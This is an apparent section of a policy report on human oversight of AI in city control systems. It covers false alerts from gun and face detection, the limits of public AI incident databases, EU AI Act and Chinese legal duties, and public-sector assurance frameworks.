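Officers spoke briefly to six of the ten people wrongly flagged in London and did not stop the other four, presumably because they saw that the four did not match, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. Even in a system with very few false alerts, the human check came too late for most of the people affected, though a short conversation is a mild harm.

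A gunshot alert is more dangerous because officers arrive expecting someone armed. The Hill's *ShotSpotter technology does little stop gun crime* reports that 1,056 of Chicago's alerts appeared to lead directly to an investigatory stop. That is only 2% of the alerts, but a dispatcher who later cancels the call cannot undo the stop. The Chicago Office of Inspector General also found evidence that frequent alerts in an area had changed how some officers perceive and treat people there. If so, even an alert that police dismissed can later harm people in the area by adding to its reputation for gunfire.

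This kind of harm builds up even when operators correctly reject every false alarm, if the rejected alerts stay in the area's statistics. A city can remove them from the maps it uses to plan patrols but keep them in the log for auditors. It can also tell officers on the way to a scene how often alerts of that kind have been correct there, which might make them less likely to treat the first person they meet as a suspect.

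People can challenge an alert only if they know it existed. When an SNCF operator followed up an alert about a trespasser in a tunnel, the official report of the offence named the operator who saw the trespasser on camera but did not mention the AI. The Comité d'évaluation explains that this was because a human had made the observation. The trespasser really was in the tunnel, so the omission probably did no harm. But a record written the same way would also omit the AI's role when police stopped someone by mistake, and that person would have more use for the information.

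## What incident records show and what they miss

Three public databases collect cases in which AI has harmed someone or nearly did. They are a good source of examples for anyone planning oversight of a city's AI, but a poor guide to how often such AI fails. All three rely on published accounts, usually from news outlets. As a rule, the most carefully edited one also excludes many of the faults that a control room would see most often.

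### Who submits a case and who checks it

The AI Incident Database was inspired by the public list where security researchers record software flaws, and is meant to make known failures less likely to recur. By 2024 it contained more than 750 incidents and over 3,000 reports about them, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and an editor decides whether to include it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors five tests. There must be a specific event, an identifiable AI system and at least one source that supports the essentials. The harm or near harm must go beyond ordinary inconvenience, and it must be unlikely to have happened in the same way without the AI. Editors do not rule on whether an allegation is true, so their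 entries often use words like "reportedly".

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses language models instead of editors for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process:

1. A news service sorts more than 150,000 articles a day into events. About 1,000 of these events involve AI.
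2. A small language model discards the events that seem irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, where AI directly or indirectly led to harm, or as hazards, where it plausibly could.
3. The models label each article about the event in the same way. If most of the articles get a different label, the event takes that one.
4. Another model writes the title, the summary and the type of harm from three of the articles.
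5. The same model compares the event with similar entries and merges any that match.

The OECD does not independently verify the articles. It is developing a form for outside submissions.

The third database, AIAAIC, began in 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI. It covers controversies as well as incidents, with a particular focus on cases where secrecy caused a backlash. Its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, requires people to give their real name, describe what happened and link to trusted coverage. AIAAIC then reviews each submission against its criteria. The form has no question about who noticed the fault or how long it took to correct, two of the things an overseer most needs to know.

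### City cases in the databases

At least seven entries in the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor concern AI that does the kind of work a city brain does, but none of the seven is about traffic signals. The AI Incident Database lists a jaywalking camera in Ningbo and two cases involving Omnilert, a company whose software looks for guns in camera images. The OECD's monitor lists one of the same Omnilert cases, Seattle's prompts on emergency calls, New Orleans's screening of repeat calls, and an AI that coaches callers through CPR.

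The OECD monitor's entries on emergency calls include a success. *AI System ChatCPR Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in CPR Guidance* (2026) summarises research in which the AI gave more accurate instructions than human dispatchers. Counting every entry as a failure would therefore overstate the number of failures.

There are probably more city cases than these seven, because neither database makes them easy to find. The OECD files its entry on Seattle's ambulance calls under "Government, security, and defence", the category it also uses for a North Korean missile test. The AI Incident Database's published list of preferred terms includes deepfake creators and legal drafting systems, but not dispatch software or traffic signals.

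Duplicate entries inflate incident totals. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 18,100 entries in early October 2026. Two of the newest were about the same fake video of an Indian actress, and two others both included the theft of data on 146 loan agents in South Korea.

### What went wrong in the Seattle entry

The OECD entry on Seattle lists death as the type of harm and cites a wrongful-death lawsuit, although Pamela Hogan's wait for an ambulance was in 2022, before the AI began giving live prompts.

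Beekman's article treats the lawsuit and the AI as separate matters, but a model that condenses several articles into a few sentences can easily conflate them. Labelling each article separately does little to prevent this, because articles about the same story tend to mention the same lawsuit. If the model mislabels one, it will probably mislabel the others too, and the majority label will be wrong.

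The mistake also affects the "incident" label, because the entry's explanation lists the lawsuit among the harms that justify it. Without the lawsuit, the remaining harm is delayed ambulances, and nobody has published a comparison showing that the AI caused any delay, so "hazard" would have been the safer label. The AI may well have harmed other callers, but the lawsuit is not evidence of that.

A human editor using the AI Incident Database's tests would have been more likely to notice, because asking whether the harm would have happened without the AI draws attention to the dates. The OECD could add a similar check with little effort. The model would extract when the harm happened and when the AI came into use, and a person would review any entry where the harm came first. The monitor's classifiers are OpenAI models from 2024, and current models should be able to do this easily.

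Later corrections may not reach a summary either. The monitor generates the summary when it creates the entry, and stops adding articles about the event after four days. The OECD's *New Orleans Used AI to Answer 911 Calls Without Public Disclosure* (2026), dated 6 August, gives three years of use, but the head of the local 911 agency said about two. The agency has posted on its website a revised version of a news story, *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (2026), marked 10 August, with a statement calling its very limited use of the tool a success. The agency has an obvious interest in saying so, but the OECD's summary does not mention the dispute.

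### Five ways a city system can fail

Failures are easier to learn from when sorted by the missing safeguard than by the type of technology. Two of the cases below did not clearly involve AI, but they are included because a city brain could fail in the same way.

| Failure | Case | Was AI involved? | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong detection** | Ningbo, 2018 | Yes, facial recognition | Someone to look at the picture before the system displayed it |
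| **Cancellation that did not reach the people acting** | Baltimore County, 2025 | Yes, gun detection | A check on the alert's status before police set off |
| **Common-cause outage** | San Francisco, 2025 | Yes, in driverless cars, not in a city platform | A fallback tested with everything failing at once |
| **Warning not acted on** | Zhengzhou flood, 2021 | Not established; a comparable city system | A department with a duty to act |
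| **Deliberate misuse** | Henan health codes, 2022 | Not established; a comparable city system | Approval from outside the department |

On 21 November 2018, a large street screen in Ningbo, China, showed Dong Mingzhu, chair of the air-conditioner maker Gree, as a jaywalker. The camera had picked up her face from an advertisement on a passing bus. Engadget (2018) reported that the screen also displayed her government ID and her name, with the wrong surname. The traffic police admitted the mistake after a photo of the screen spread on the social network Weibo, where users made fun of it.

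The police corrected the mistake the same day. Li's *Facial recognition snares China’s air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking* reports that they deleted the picture and promised a complete upgrade to reduce false recognition. In Biometric Update's *Facial recognition system in China mistakes bus ad for jaywalker* (2018), the police say they had already completed the upgrade. Neither article explains what changed, though a person who looked at the picture would have seen that the face was on a bus advertisement.

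Dong's fame probably helped, since many people recognised her and knew something was wrong. Someone unknown might have had to persuade the police alone. The AI Incident Database has 24 reports on the case, about six times its 2024 average per case.

The gun alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, is much better documented. On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's software flagged a student, Taki Allen, who was holding a bag of Doritos. Police came with guns drawn and handcuffed him. The short summaries in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1250* and the OECD's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon* (2025) present this as a false detection. They leave out the most useful fact, which is that staff had cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

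Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives a timeline of the alert and the response. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and three reviewers, one of them from the county police, had cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon.

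Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that fifteen people had received the notification, ten of them in the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal had opened it from a text message and zoomed in on the student's hand, which can cause someone on a phone to miss the cancellation. The principal noticed it only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

The human check quickly caught the false alert, but it did not protect the student, because cancelling the alert ended the official procedure without stopping the other people who had seen it. The school system says that most recipients get these notifications only "for awareness", but a head teacher who receives a picture of a possible gunman can hardly be expected to do nothing.

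The inspector recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using the company's app instead of text messages, and training executive staff and police twice a year. Staff said administrators had received training before the launch, but no attendance logs confirmed it. The recommendations are sensible, but they still depend on the principal reading the right message. A police call-taker who had to check the alert's status before sending anyone would have caught the mistake regardless of what the principal had read.

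The inspector and Omnilert also disagreed about what triggered the alert. Omnilert blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the inspector concluded that the cause was the position and movement of the student's hand. The repair depends on the cause, since better handling of shiny packaging will not help if the system is misreading hands.

Another Omnilert alert brought police to nearby Parkville High School a few weeks later. Officers searched the building and found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. That looks like a more ordinary false detection, which better cancellation messages might not have prevented.

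A common-cause outage is a single fault that disables several things at once, sometimes including the backup. During San Francisco's blackout in December 2025, driverless cars stalled in the streets, where other road users could easily see them. A city brain has a similar weakness if its cameras, servers and operators' phones all depend on one power supply.

When many vehicles or junctions need help at once, there may be too few operators to respond promptly. Suppose ten remote operators each need two minutes to handle a stopped vehicle or a junction fault. They can handle 300 requests an hour if the requests are spread out, but if all 300 arrive together, the last one takes an hour to resolve. Testing the fallback at one junction on a quiet morning would not reveal this delay.

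Tsai and colleagues partly blamed poor communication between departments for Zhengzhou's failures in the 2021 Henan flood, and did not identify an AI error. The case is relevant because a correct warning helps only if a department is required to act on it and has the means to do so. Seattle's 2019 memo on bias is an example of the same problem over a longer period.

The officials who turned bank customers' health codes red in 2022 deliberately misused the system. The customers noticed, but an accuracy test of the software would not have detected the misuse. The case might not qualify for the AI Incident Database, since the officials could have done the same harm with a plain list of names. Requiring another department to approve any change to more than, say, 50 people's status would have made the misuse harder to carry out quietly.

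### Why the number of entries is not a failure rate

The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × failure rate × chance that a failure gets into the record

Suppose one city has AI running 1,000 junctions and another has it running 200. In a year the larger system causes harm 100 times and the smaller one 60 times, so the smaller one's rate of harm per junction is three times as high. If reporters learn of half the cases in the first city and 5% in the second, the database will show 50 incidents for the larger system and three for the smaller one, which will look far safer even though it is worse.

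Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that the database is likely to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language news, and to underrepresent ordinary administrative harm. Most city brains are in China, and much of what they do is ordinary administration, so a short list of Chinese cases does not show that these systems rarely cause harm.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. MIT's *Incident timeline*, which uses a language model to classify the same database, finds that systems for generating images, voices and video now account for around half of reported incidents, and that the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. The number of incidents in that second group could still have risen. If 40 of 100 incidents involve unreliable AI one year and 60 of 300 do a few years later, the share has halved but the number has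 risen by half.

The OECD's methodology page for its monitor gives two different figures for new incidents and hazards, about ten a day and about 30 a day. Its paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sensibly treats the data as a record of media coverage.

The AI Incident Database's deliberate exclusions are the bigger problem for a city. A robot that starts moving dangerously counts as near harm if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because a built-in safeguard worked. The database also excludes outages without serious consequences, however many people they affect.

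These rules are reasonable for an archive of harm, but for a city's signals they would exclude a junction where the conflict monitor stopped the lights, a controller that rejected an impossible plan, and a night when the whole district ran on its fixed timetable. A city needs to know about all three because they show how often it relies on its last safeguard.

### What a municipal log should hold

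A city can record these events itself, in much more detail than a public database does. The Kenwood case is a convenient example because much is known about it.

| What to record | Entry for Kenwood |
|---|---|
| **The AI's output, with the image or data behind it** | Possible gun; the picture of the student's hand |
| **Who received it, and when each person opened it** | Five school staff and ten police; the principal opened the video but missed the cancellation |
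| **What people decided, and when** | Three reviewers cancelled the alert by 7:06 p.m. |
| **What happened on the ground** | Police arrived at 7:23, drew guns and handcuffed the student |
| **Who noticed each fault** | The reviewers noticed the false alarm within two minutes; the principal noticed the cancellation after the police search |
| **Harm or near miss** | Harm |
| **What changed afterwards** | Retraining in November |

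The field most worth adding to an incident record is the time when each person opened the message, which is also the field a city would be most likely to omit. If the log included only the first decision, Kenwood would appear as a false alarm that staff caught in two minutes. The inspector found that fewer than 1% of the system's thousands of alerts had required a call to police, but that figure does not show how many cancelled alerts reached the police anyway.

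Each entry should also include the software version and the alert threshold. Atherton and McGregor point out that a product can change substantially while keeping its name, so last year's failures may be weak evidence of how this year's model will perform.

A city should define **near misses** more broadly than the AI Incident Database does, and log every case in which a human or automated safeguard stopped the AI. Suppose a dispatch system harms two callers a year on average, and staff catch another 200 mistakes in time. If the AI becomes twice as unreliable, four callers may be harmed in a year, but even with no change in reliability, four or more would be harmed by chance in about one year in seven. Near misses would rise from about 17 a month to 33, which a supervisor could notice within weeks.

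A rise in recorded near misses could also mean that people have become better at reporting them. Logging them automatically where possible helps, for example whenever a controller rejects a plan. Managers should keep the numbers out of staff appraisals, because people who are marked down for near misses will soon report very few of them.

**Override** records should include the reason for each override and its outcome, as well as a total count. An operator who never overrides the AI may have an excellent AI or may have stopped paying attention. Overrides can also be wrong, as the Swedish dispatch trial found, so someone should later check a sample of them and a sample of cases where the operator accepted the AI's advice.

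**The amount of use** is needed to calculate rates. For signals, it is the number of hours each junction spent under AI control, in fallback and out of action. For dispatch, it is the number of calls the AI analysed, and for cameras, the hours of footage. If staff cancelled 3,000 alerts in a year and six still led to a police response, the rate is one in 500, and the city can compare it with next year's.

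Staff will not see every failure. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. In a city, the department running the AI would have to report serious failures by whatever deadline the law sets. Operators could report smaller ones without asking a manager, and residents could report what they see in the street. The hidden queue in the first section's example would probably enter the log through a resident's complaint, because the AI's data showed nothing wrong.

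Somebody outside the operating department should keep the log, and nobody should be able to delete an entry. The officials in Henan would have had little reason to record honestly why they had turned the health codes red. Automatic entries, copied at once to the city's auditor, would not depend on officials' cooperation.

Cities would learn more from their incident records if they all used the same format. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes one for a related field, partly because existing databases lack a standard way to document that field's incidents. If 20 cities each have one cancelled alert a year that still sends police to the scene, each will probably treat it as one person's mistake. If they compared logs, they would see that the same fault had occurred in all 20 cities.

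## What the law requires of suppliers and city authorities

The European Union's AI Act (2024) will require some logging, reporting and human oversight for some of a city brain's functions, but mostly not until December 2027. The Act regulates AI according to its risks, and most of the duties that matter to a control room apply only to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III.

The Act divides the duties between "providers" and "deployers". A provider is the supplier that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is the body that uses the system, such as a city's traffic department. A city that builds its own model and puts it into service is both.

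### Which functions are on the list

| Function | High-risk under the Act? | Must the city assess the effect on people's rights? |
|---|---|---|
| **Traffic signals** | Only if the AI is a "safety component" | No |
| **Emergency calls and dispatch** | Yes, with narrow exemptions | Yes |
| **Crowds, intruders, abandoned bags, gunshots** | Not by name | Only if another entry on the list applies |
| **Live facial recognition by police** | Illegal, with a few exceptions that count as high-risk | Yes |

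Emergency dispatch is the clearest case. Annex III covers AI intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, to prioritize calls, or to triage emergency patients. Seattle's prompts and New Orleans's screening of repeat calls would probably both be covered if they were used in Europe. Having a dispatcher make the final decision, as Seattle does, does not change this.

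A supplier can still claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only looks for patterns in decisions that people have already made. Corti's first use in Seattle, checking completed calls, might have qualified. The live prompts almost certainly would not have, so a European supplier would have had to reclassify the tool before the fire department switched them on. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, shortens the registration form for exempt systems. The supplier must still document why its system is exempt, and national authorities can ask to see that documentation.

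Traffic signals are much harder to classify. Road traffic is one of six areas of infrastructure on the list, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, but the entry covers only safety components. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that a city uses solely for "performance optimisation" or "service efficiency", with no bearing on safety, does not qualify.

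A supplier of signal software can therefore argue that its AI only improves traffic flow. This argument is stronger at junctions with better protections outside the AI, since a working conflict monitor means the optimiser can cause only delay. A city could reply that an optimiser that also handles pre-emption endangers health when it fails, which alone makes it a safety component. That reply seems right for pre-emption but weaker for an optimiser that only sets ordinary green times. The supplier determines the intended purpose, so a city that wants the high-risk duties to apply should write the safety function into the contract.

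Official guidance might settle some of these cases. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) has a separate part on emergency calls and dispatch. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, and could change the examples before adopting a final version.

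### The gap for cameras that identify nobody

No entry in Annex III names the detection of crowds, intruders, abandoned luggage or gunfire. The French Olympic software would therefore mostly fall outside the high-risk rules, although its alerts can lead armed police to approach a stranger. The biometric entries cover identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive characteristics and recognising emotions. The law-enforcement entries include tools that estimate a person's risk of offending or assess the reliability of evidence. Counting people per square metre does none of these things, and the entry that covers road traffic does not extend to railway platforms.

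Some behaviour detectors could be high-risk under another entry on the list, emotion recognition. The Act defines this as inferring a person's "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, which can include the way someone moves. A model that flags two people already fighting detects only movement, but one that flags a man as about to start a fight infers his intention, so it may well be high-risk. Suppliers therefore have an obvious reason to describe their products as detecting only movement. Software that follows one person through a station and scores their behaviour for the police might count as profiling, which is also on the list.

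The same gap affects predictions of crime. The Act bans AI that predicts, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. A forecast about a street corner, like those made in Beijing's Haidian district, generally falls outside that ban because it concerns a place.

European data-protection law still applies to the cameras, and France needed a special law to run its tests. But people lose the protection of the duties specific to AI. For example, the trespasser in the French railway tunnel would have no right under the AI Act to learn that software had raised the alert.

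Live facial recognition has the strictest rules. Police may use it in public places only to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A national law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must authorise it beforehand. In urgent cases police may start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete the results if they don't get it. London's practice of scanning crowds for many wanted people at once would be hard to fit into those exceptions.

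### What suppliers and cities will have to do

Under Article 14, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. They must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. For a signal optimiser, that would mean switching the junction to a tested fixed timetable.

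Other articles require suppliers to build in automatic logging and to make their systems robust, which may include backup plans. The logs must help people trace risks, but the Act does not prescribe every field, so a city may have to ask the supplier to record when each person opened an alert.

Article 26 sets out the city's main duties. The city must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or rights, the city must suspend use of the system and inform the supplier and the national authority. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, a notice that Seattle's callers did not receive.

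Because cities keep connecting one city-brain module to another, a model can end up serving a new purpose. A city might buy a model that estimates ambulance arrival times for a public website, then use it to decide which crew goes to a patient. This change of purpose makes the model a high-risk system and the city its provider. Under the European Union's amendment, the original supplier must then hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give the city technical access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it clearly specified beforehand that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system, so a city should check for such a statement before signing.

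Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, what could harm them, who will oversee the AI, and how people can complain. The amendment lets a city refer to parts of its existing data-protection assessment to avoid repeating work. However, a city may be tempted to reuse its assessment of how it stores recordings when it should be assessing who could get an ambulance late.

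Critical infrastructure is exempt from the rights assessment and from the right to an explanation of the AI's role in decisions that seriously affect a person. Neither therefore applies to a signal optimiser, even one that counts as high-risk. The exemptions are understandable because a traffic light makes no decision about a named individual, but a rights assessment would be a good way to find groups who wait longer at crossings, such as older pedestrians.

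### When a supplier has to report harm

Article 73 requires suppliers to report serious incidents to the national authority. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust as the aims. The deadline depends on the harm and runs from when the supplier, or in some cases the city, becomes aware of the incident:

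- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a widespread infringement
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights

These are maximum time limits. The supplier must report as soon as it has established that the AI caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have caused it, and it can send an incomplete report first.

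Olarte Moure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, a law firm's summary of the draft guidance, includes systems that "may cause" such harm. The Act's definition covers only incidents that directly or indirectly led to that harm. If a dispatcher catches a wrong priority code in time to prevent harm, nobody has to report it under Article 73. Such near misses may appear only in the city's own log.

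### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment, dated 8 July 2026, delayed them by 16 months for the uses in Annex III.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| **Limits on live facial recognition; ban on predicting crime solely from profiling** | 2 February 2025 |
| **Telling people that they are talking to an AI** | 2 August 2026 |
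| **Articles 14, 26 and 27 for new Annex III systems** | 2 December 2027 |
| **The same duties for public authorities' older systems** | 2 August 2030 |

A European version of New Orleans's call-screening AI would therefore already have to tell callers it is a machine, unless this was obvious. Staff training is also a current duty, but the amendment weakened it, so suppliers and cities must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI without having to guarantee any particular level. The stronger duty to give overseers the necessary competence is in Article 26, which does not apply yet.

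On the most natural reading, a dispatch supplier has nothing it must report under Article 73 until December 2027. The amended timetable, reproduced in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, does not postpone the reporting duty itself. The law firm Latham & Watkins had likewise expected the reporting guidance to apply from August 2026. But the duty concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are postponed.

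The deadline for older systems matters more to cities than the main delay to the high-risk rules. A system on the market before 2 December 2027 generally comes under those rules only if its design changes significantly after that date, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. The grace period depends on when the supplier sold the first unit of a model. A city could buy an unchanged dispatch tool in 2029 and still benefit from the grace period because another city bought the same model in 2027.

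One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A supplier that follows an official European standard can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide that its research service has kept up to date, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard for high-risk AI by October 2026. That standard covers suppliers' quality management, and there was still none on human oversight.

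Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has mainly given itself more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but the point about time also holds for those who want stricter oversight. The sixteen months are useful if the standards bodies spend them working out what effective oversight of a dispatcher's screen looks like. Otherwise, they only leave callers unprotected for longer.

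### Chinese law and the city brain

Chinese lawmakers have given more attention to building city brains. In January 2019, Hangzhou's data administration released a proposal for managing the city's system, EHangzhou reported. The following year, the city's legislators planned an ordinance to advance the project, according to the Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou to support 'city brain' plan with legislation* (2020). The ordinance took effect in 2021, but its definition of a city brain does not specify what the algorithms may decide.

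In December 2020, Zhejiang, the surrounding province, passed a regulation to promote the digital economy. It also covers digital government, with chapters on digital governance and legal liability. China Daily's *Zhejiang legislates for digital economy development* (2021) reports that governments from county level upward must maintain a system for network and data security and strengthen supervision of how people collect, use and disclose personal data. These duties help prevent theft and leaks but do much less to prevent wrong decisions, since an AI can misjudge a caller even when its data are secure.

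National law goes further in protecting individuals. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 also binds state bodies, and several of its rules bear on a city brain:

- **Human alternatives.** A person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects their rights, and can refuse a decision made solely by automated means.
- **Security and emergency plans.** Whoever handles the data must protect them and prepare a plan for security incidents involving personal information. The plan concerns leaks and losses, so it need not cover a dispatch model that ranks patients wrongly.
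- **Complaints.** The body handling the data must provide a convenient way to make requests and give reasons when it refuses one. The person can then go to court.
- **Responsibility.** If a state body neglects its duties, a higher body or the data-protection authority orders it to correct the problem, and the responsible officials face disciplinary action.

In the uses this report covers, the right to refuse solely automated decisions protects people less than it appears to. Once an operator has clicked "accept", the city can say that the decision was not solely automated, even if the operator never rejects anything.

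Fines have a firmer safeguard. Under China's revised Administrative Penalty Law, also from 2021, authorities must review what a camera recorded before using it as evidence for a penalty, and must make it easy for the person to see the record and respond. The Hangzhou taxi driver would have needed this check. The revision came after Dong Mingzhu's face appeared on the street screen in Ningbo, and it might not have prevented that display anyway, because it governs penalties.

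Much of the enforcement stays inside the government. Zhengzhou's disciplinary authorities punished officials for turning bank customers' health codes red in 2022, so internal control can have consequences. But they acted after a public outcry. Superiors have no similar reason to investigate a department that quietly accepts bad alerts, particularly if they set the appraisal targets themselves.

### An ambulance with the wrong priority code

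In an invented case, a man phones the emergency number in an EU city on 3 March 2028. He describes tiredness and pressure in his stomach. An AI that first went on sale in January 2028 suggests a priority code that gives the ambulance two hours to arrive, and the dispatcher accepts it. The man is having a heart attack. The crew arrives after 90 minutes, and he dies in hospital.

1. **Noticing.** The dispatcher has the first chance. The supplier must have explained the AI's known limits, and the dispatch service must have chosen and trained someone able to question the code. The hospital has the next chance, because it makes the diagnosis. But nothing in Article 26 clearly obliges the dispatch service to match its calls with hospital records, so the error could remain invisible until the family complains.
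2. **Stopping.** The dispatcher can reject the code during the call. Stopping the AI altogether falls to the service, which must suspend it once there is reason to think that it endangers callers. Dispatchers then have to triage without it.
3. **Logging.** The service must keep the AI's logs until at least 3 September. If the family's lawyer first writes in October, the service may have lawfully deleted the best evidence.
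4. **Reporting.** Suppose the service connects the death to the AI on 10 April and tells the supplier at once, as it must. The supplier has until 20 April to report to the national authority. Had the man survived with serious heart damage, it would have had until 25 April. The supplier must also investigate, and may not change the system in a way that could affect the investigation before informing the authority.
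5. **Answering to the family.** The AI Act lets people complain to the authority, but it provides no compensation. A claim against the dispatch service would depend on the country's rules on public liability. For the supplier, there is a new EU directive on defective products, which covers software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume that a product was defective if the supplier withholds relevant evidence or has broken mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.

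If the same AI had instead first gone on sale in November 2026 and its design had not changed since, the AI Act's duties in the first four steps would not apply to the dispatch service until August 2030, and the new product-liability rules would probably not cover the original software. The man's family would have to rely on national law and whatever records the service had chosen to keep.

In Hangzhou, the dispatch service would have had to assess the risks to personal information before using the AI for automated decisions, and to keep that assessment for at least three years. This is longer than Europe's minimum for keeping logs, but the assessment would describe the system in general and might contain nothing about this call. The right to refuse an automated decision would not help, because a dispatcher took part and the caller did not know there was anything to refuse. The service's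 superiors in government could demand corrections and discipline staff. To get compensation, the family would have to rely on China's general rules on civil or state liability and show what the AI had recommended.

### Whether a duty to oversee produces oversight

The objection to Article 14 is that a legal requirement to watch an AI cannot make a person notice its mistakes. The experiments on dispatchers and officials give this objection a good deal of support. The Act requires effective oversight but does not state how many of the AI's errors an overseer should catch. A dispatch service could show the authority a training certificate, an organisation chart and a stop button, and still have dispatchers who accept wrong codes. The certificate would then make a weak system look safe, which is Ben Green's worry about such rules.

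Defenders of the duty can reply that it works through people outside the control room. Under the AI Act, a service like Seattle's would need a rights assessment, a registered system, a notice to callers and a log. A family could use these to show that the AI suggested the wrong code and that the service knew about the risk. A supplier that may have to pay for such mistakes has a reason to improve the alert, and it can do that far more easily than a dispatcher can become more vigilant.

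The reply is convincing when somebody knows that harm occurred, but not when a patient's death looks natural or the residents of a side street blame the traffic. It also applies more strongly to suppliers than to cities, because each EU country decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies. A supplier facing a lawsuit also has a strong incentive to argue that a trained dispatcher could have rejected the code. If courts accept this argument too readily, the duty of oversight will shift liability from the company that built the model to a dispatcher who had a minute to check the code.

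A standard on human oversight could answer much of the objection by requiring a dispatch service to report to the authority each year what share of planted errors its dispatchers caught. If they caught six out of fifty, the service could no longer present the dispatcher as an effective safeguard, and a court could consider that figure alongside the training certificate.

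## Public-sector assurance frameworks and how an audit is done

A city that wants to check its AI before the law requires it can borrow from the assurance frameworks that national governments have written for their own departments. These frameworks mostly cover how officials should describe a system and its risks. They give much less guidance on measuring how often the system is wrong, and none of them is binding on cities, so a city has to plan most of the audit itself.

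### What each framework makes a public body do

| Framework | What the body must do | Who checks | Does it bind cities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard** | Publish a record of each tool and how it influences decisions | The department writes its own record | No, only recommended |
| **Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making** | Score the system's impact, publish the result and keep it up to date | Peer reviewers, for all but the lowest impact level | No |
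| **US memorandum M-25-21** | Test and monitor high-impact AI, train its operators, and offer appeals | A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the AI | No |
| **Australia's national framework and federal AI policy** | Keep a register, assess impacts and report high-risk uses | The agency, which reports to a central digital agency | No |

Britain has required central government to use its algorithmic transparency standard since February 2024. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers tools, including pilots, that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with people directly. A score that sets someone's priority for a public service would count. Forecasts of road use usually would not, because they do not lead to decisions about individuals, so it is unclear whether a signal optimiser would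 need a record. A few local bodies have joined voluntarily, including Sutton Council in London, which Computer Weekly counted among ten organisations that had opted in.

Canada's directive uses a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, to assign each system a level from one to four. From level two, the department must commission a peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Since 2023, the department must also publish the assessment and at least a summary of the review before the system starts, as the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains. It must update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*), which would be useful for a city brain because a new module can make a harmless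 model risky. But the directive covers only administrative decisions, meaning those that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, so it clearly applies to fines but probably not to green lights. A further review was due to produce a new text in late spring 2025, according to GCcollab's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, so a city should copy from the latest version.

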